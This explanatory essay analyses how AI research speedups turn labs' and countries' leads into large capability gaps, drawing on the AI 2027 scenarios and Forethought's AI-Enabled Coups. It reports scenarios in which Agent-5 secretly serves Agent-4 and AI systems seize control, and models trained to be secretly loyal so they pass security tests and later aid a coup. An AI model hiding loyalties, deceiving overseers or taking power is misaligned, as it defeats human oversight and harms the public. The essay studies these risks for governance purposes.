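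The benefit of AI help also varies by field. In cybersecurity, defenders can find and repair flaws with the same tools attackers use. AI could quickly design a vaccine against a new virus, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute it. When overseers of an AI company need AI help, the most capable assistant may be the system they are investigating. By December 2027 in the race ending, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders consult Agent-5, which secretly works for Agent-4. An older or independently built AI would be safer to rely on, but it might not understand what it was checking.

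Institutions seem able to speed up enough to keep pace with today's speedups in AI research. At 1.7x, a six-month inquiry would have to finish in about three and a half months to span no more progress than before, and prepared rules and AI help could plausibly save that much time. At 50x, it would have to finish in less than four days, so almost every important decision would need to be set as a rule before the speedup began.

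## How do faster multipliers change who holds power?

A company three months ahead of a rival leads by whatever it achieved in those three months. If the rival follows the same path at the same pace, it stays three months behind however fast both companies go, but the gap in capability grows with the overall speedup.

| Overall speedup | Progress multiplier, if software is half of progress | Ordinary progress in a 3-month lead | Ordinary progress in a 9-month lead |
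|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2 | 4.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 1.7x | 2.4 | 5 months | 15 months |
| 5x | 9 | 15 months | nearly 4 years |
| 50x | 99 | 12.5 years | 37.5 years |

Even at 50x, the rival will have the leader's current AI in three months. A 12.5-year gap therefore decides who holds power only if the leader can do something in those three months that the rival can't reverse, such as disabling the rival's data centres or taking control of a government. If the leader only carries on with its research, the gap eventually closes, because software has limits and a rival on the same path reaches them three months after the leader.

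### When the lag itself grows

A rival with fewer chips than the leader can't progress at the same pace. The AI Futures Project's rule is that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times as fast. Under that rule, a rival with half the leader's compute would take 1.6 times as long to do the same research, and one with a fifth would take about 3 times as long.

If the leader's takeoff lasts ten months and a rival with equal compute starts three months later, the rival finishes three months behind. With half the leader's compute, it finishes about nine months behind, and with a fifth, about two years behind. Unequal compute has the same proportional effect in a slow takeoff, but the rival then has years to buy chips or copy methods.

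### The race in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project puts OpenBrain 3 to 9 months ahead of other companies in late 2025. DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and later gets closer. The table converts DeepCent's lag into ordinary progress by interpolating between the story's multipliers, and uses the supplement's multiplier of 250 for November.

| Date in the story | DeepCent's lag | Gap in ordinary progress |
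|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | about 7 months |
| August 2027 | 2 months | about 1.5 years |
| October 2027 | 2 months | about 4 years |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | about 10 years |

DeepCent halves its lag over this period, but the gap in capability grows from seven months to ten years, almost entirely because of the multiplier.

In August, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. A two-month lag would produce this gap even if the companies had equal compute, because OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 in June. The story's text, as Manuel reposted it, explains DeepCent's slower pace mainly by its shortage of compute, but a shortage would show up as a longer lag, which is what happens by November.

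In the slowdown ending, DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain in December 2027 because OpenBrain has gone back to build a safer model. By February, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent has 150. If both kept those multipliers for three months, OpenBrain would gain a lead of about 12.5 years of ordinary progress, or about three weeks of research at its own accelerated pace. The true gap would probably be larger, because each multiplier compares a company with a version of itself that doesn't use AI, and DeepCent's version would have only a fifth of OpenBrain's compute.

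#### Theft

China's theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 depends on OpenBrain's security and could have happened at any multiplier. By then, OpenBrain can keep out the best criminal hackers but not a determined government. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the model in 25 pieces from 25 servers, and finish in under two hours.

The multiplier affects how much a stolen model is worth. Agent-1 would have made Chinese research almost 50 percent faster, whereas Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Chinese leaders expect only one chance to steal a model, so they have a reason to wait for a better one. Faster automated research also makes the stolen model obsolete sooner. Seven months after the theft, OpenBrain has Agent-4 and a multiplier of 50, and tighter security forces DeepCent to train its own successors to the stolen model.

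#### Pooled compute

The Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research in mid-2026, when OpenBrain's multiplier is only about 1.5. A collective led by DeepCent gets nearly half of China's AI compute, and almost all of it by August 2027. A government could make this political decision without automated AI research. Pooling also can't make up for having too little compute. In August, China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, compared with 20 percent for OpenBrain alone and 70 percent for all American companies together, and export controls make the shortage hard to fix.

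The United States pools its compute only in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain's lead is shrinking, so the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the leading AI projects at five other companies. The companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. Their heads cooperate in return for places in the merged project. The AI Futures Project says this cooperation makes the merger politically and legally possible.

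Real proposals for a single American AI project came before any large speedup in research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government might be able to create one under the same act, and cites a congressional commission that called in 2024 for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Faster automated research would make such proposals more urgent, but governments may adopt them anyway because of security or national rivalry.

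#### The committee

After the merger, the Oversight Committee controls the most powerful AI in the world. Its 10 to 20 members are company leaders or officials, including the President. Every member has to approve changes to the rules the AI follows. Members can read each other's conversations with the AI, so none can secretly use it to plot against the rest.

The committee's members do not all support the same presidential candidate, and enough of them vote to give both campaigns equal access to the AI. The 2028 election is therefore mostly fair. The AI Futures Project considers it plausible that the committee would later give up its power, but also that it would use its AI to end democracy. In the race ending, the AI systems take control from everyone, so it no longer matters which people rule.

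Politics determines who sits on the committee and what its rules are, but the multiplier leaves everyone outside the project with far weaker AI and gives the committee an argument for keeping control. When the opposition candidate proposes putting the AI under Congress, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow.

### Seizing power from inside a company

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. Coups have always needed soldiers, officials and other supporters, any of whom can refuse to help or expose the plot. AI that could replace these people would remove that protection.

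AI could help a few people seize power in three ways. Leaders might staff an army or a government with AI that obeys only them. The head of an AI company might train models to be secretly loyal to him or her, so that they pass security tests and later help with a coup. A small group might also have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

A fast research loop contributes most to the third danger. In 2025, Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that software improvements would bring three years of ordinary progress within four months of AI fully automating AI research, an average overall speedup of 9x. A company with a four-month lead would then be ahead by roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. At today's 1.7x, the same lead equals about seven months of ordinary progress. The 40 percent is a judgment that depends on the same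 uncertain returns to research as other forecasts of a software explosion.

Automation also concentrates power within the company. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, who need access to the best models to do their jobs. If AI took over those jobs, only a few executives might have that access, and fewer people would be in a position to notice or report a plot.

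Forethought uses a fictional government project in 2030 to illustrate how the dangers combine. The project's director gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him, then orders it to make every later model secretly loyal to him. Outside experts can't find the hidden loyalty because their AI is so much weaker. The army buys robots that run on the project's models, and the director eventually uses the robots to surround the White House.

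Speed has different effects at different points in this story. Replacing the researchers requires AI that can do their jobs, but not a high multiplier. Hiding the loyalty from outsiders is much easier with a large lead. The army decides whether to buy the robots, and it could refuse to rely on one supplier. The danger is greatest when one project is far ahead, though Forethought considers it serious even with several equally capable companies.

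#### Why internal use matters more than released products

Companies use their models internally before they sell them, so the public is some months behind, like a rival company. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it when *AI-Enabled Coups* came out the following April. With a three-month delay, customers are about five months of ordinary progress behind the company's staff at a 1.7x multiplier, and more than 12 years behind at 50x.

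The most dangerous abilities may never reach customers, since a company has good safety reasons not to sell a model that can design weapons. But withholding the model also gives the company's leaders an advantage that nobody outside can match. Several companies could therefore sell very similar products while one of them had much stronger AI internally, and a regulator who looked only at the products would see healthy competition.

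*AI 2027* describes similar routes to a coup, but it and *AI-Enabled Coups* are better read as one argument than as independent forecasts. *AI 2027* refers readers to *AI-Enabled Coups* for more analysis, and Kokotajlo and Lifland both commented on that report.

### What holds a leader back

*AI-Enabled Coups* also lists reasons why AI development might become less concentrated. In Epoch AI's data, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The cost of training a frontier model grows about 2.5x a year, but the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of about three each year, so groups with less money can often catch up with today's frontier in one or two years. Davidson and his co-writers still think the pressures towards concentration are stronger.

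A one-year lag matters much more when the leader is moving fast. At a 1.7x multiplier, a group one year behind is missing 20 months of ordinary progress, but at 50x it is missing 50 years. Similarly, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep ordinary users and small companies near the frontier only while a lag of several months means a modest difference in capability.

Methods also spread when people talk or change jobs. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with employees of other AI companies, and many of its secrets are simple enough to explain in conversation. Methods probably spread this way most easily at low multipliers. When AI makes a year's worth of discoveries each week, any one person can pass on only a small share of them, and few employees may understand them. One important leaked idea could still save a rival months of work.

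Limits on compute hold down the leader's multiplier, which keeps its lead small, but they also make chips more valuable than clever ideas, which favours whoever already owns the most chips. In *AI 2027*, good human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of compute, because AI does all the research in both countries.

#### From research to power

A company or country gains power from better AI only when it can use that AI to act. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Methods could also spread quickly enough to preserve a balance of power, and AI might help defenders more than attackers in some fields.

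Factory output can limit how much a country gains from a lead in robot design. American car makers build about a million cars a month, and the AI Futures Project estimates that converting a tenth of their factories might produce 100,000 robots a month. A country with a three-month lead could then build 300,000 robots before its rival started, if the factories were ready on the first day. That is a large force, but it would be the same size whether the country's designs were one year or twelve years ahead. In the story, superintelligent managers convert the factories about 5 times as fast as American industry converted its own in the Second World War.

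Hacking needs no factories, so a lead in AI could turn into power much sooner in cyberspace than in areas that depend on manufacturing. Chan and colleagues single out cyberspace as somewhere a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They also warn that this prospect could prompt rivals to threaten or attack first. In *AI 2027*, China considers war for this reason. A leading state may therefore have less time to use its advantage than its lead suggests.

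Taking over one's own country could require far less force than defeating another. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Three months might be too short to overtake a rival state's army but long enough to compromise the robots that one's own army has already bought. A fast loop therefore probably threatens checks on power within the leading country more immediately than it threatens the balance of power between countries.

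### How large are the gaps in 2026?

Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is near the bottom of the 3-to-9-month range in *AI 2027*. At an overall speedup of 1.7x, a three-month lead equals about five months of progress at the ordinary pace.

In nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI sped up first but Anthropic later overtook it, so finding a faster method first evidently didn't give OpenAI a permanent lead. But AI was contributing little to research in 2024, so this is weak evidence about what would happen at a multiplier of 10 or 25.

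AI could widen the gaps between companies even now if it helps some more than others. Suppose Anthropic's overall speedup stayed at 1.7x and a rival's at 1.3x. Anthropic would gain almost five months of ordinary progress on that rival each year, which would nearly double a three-month lead. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so nobody can say whether such a difference exists. If a gap grew this slowly, a rival could close much of it by hiring staff, buying chips or copying a training method.

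The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, also trail the strongest American models by some months. Comparing released models can understate the gap. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but the AI Futures Project thinks the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months. If released Chinese models are six months behind released American ones, and American companies use their models for three months before release, the gap between the two countries' best models could be as much as nine months, though any unreleased Chinese models would narrow it. At a 1.7x multiplier, nine months is equivalent to about 15 months of ordinary progress.

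Access to the best models is already unequal for reasons unrelated to the multiplier. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Officials apparently worried that the wrong people might use Mythos for hacking, and that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve both new customers and the government. These concerns were enough to restrict access even though AI was speeding up overall progress by well under 2x at the time.

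### Is there a point of no return?

None of these works gives a multiplier at which concentrated power becomes hard to avoid. Forethought comes closest. It calls the lead that would result from three years of progress in four months "huge", but doesn't present this as a threshold.

The gap depends on the length of the lead as much as on the speedup, so a single threshold would be hard to justify. The table shows which combinations of lead length and speedup would put a leader three years of ordinary progress ahead.

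| Lead | Overall speedup needed | Progress multiplier, if software is half of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36x | 71 |
| 3 months | 12x | 23 |
| 6 months | 6x | 11 |
| 9 months | 4x | 7 |

For OpenBrain's lead of 3 to 9 months in *AI 2027* to become a three-year advantage, the multiplier would have to be between 7 and 23. That range falls between the scenario's multipliers for a superhuman coder (5) and a superhuman AI researcher (25). Dangerous leads could therefore appear well before multipliers reach the hundreds, where the evidence is weakest. But nobody knows whether a three-year advantage in AI is enough to seize power. It might be more than enough for a company whose models already run the army's robots, but far too little for one whose government and rivals are watching closely.

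Because the gap is the speedup multiplied by the lag, governments and companies can narrow it by reducing either. The plan in *AI 2040* is meant to reduce both. It would slow research and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Forethought puts more weight on access and wants companies to share their strongest systems with several independent groups, including auditors, legislators from different parties and many of their own staff.

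Sharing access can narrow the gap within a country without slowing research. If auditors got each new model two weeks after the company's leaders instead of six months after, the gap at 5x would fall from two and a half years of ordinary progress to about ten weeks. At 50x, the same two-week delay would still leave them almost two years behind, so they would need access from the first day.
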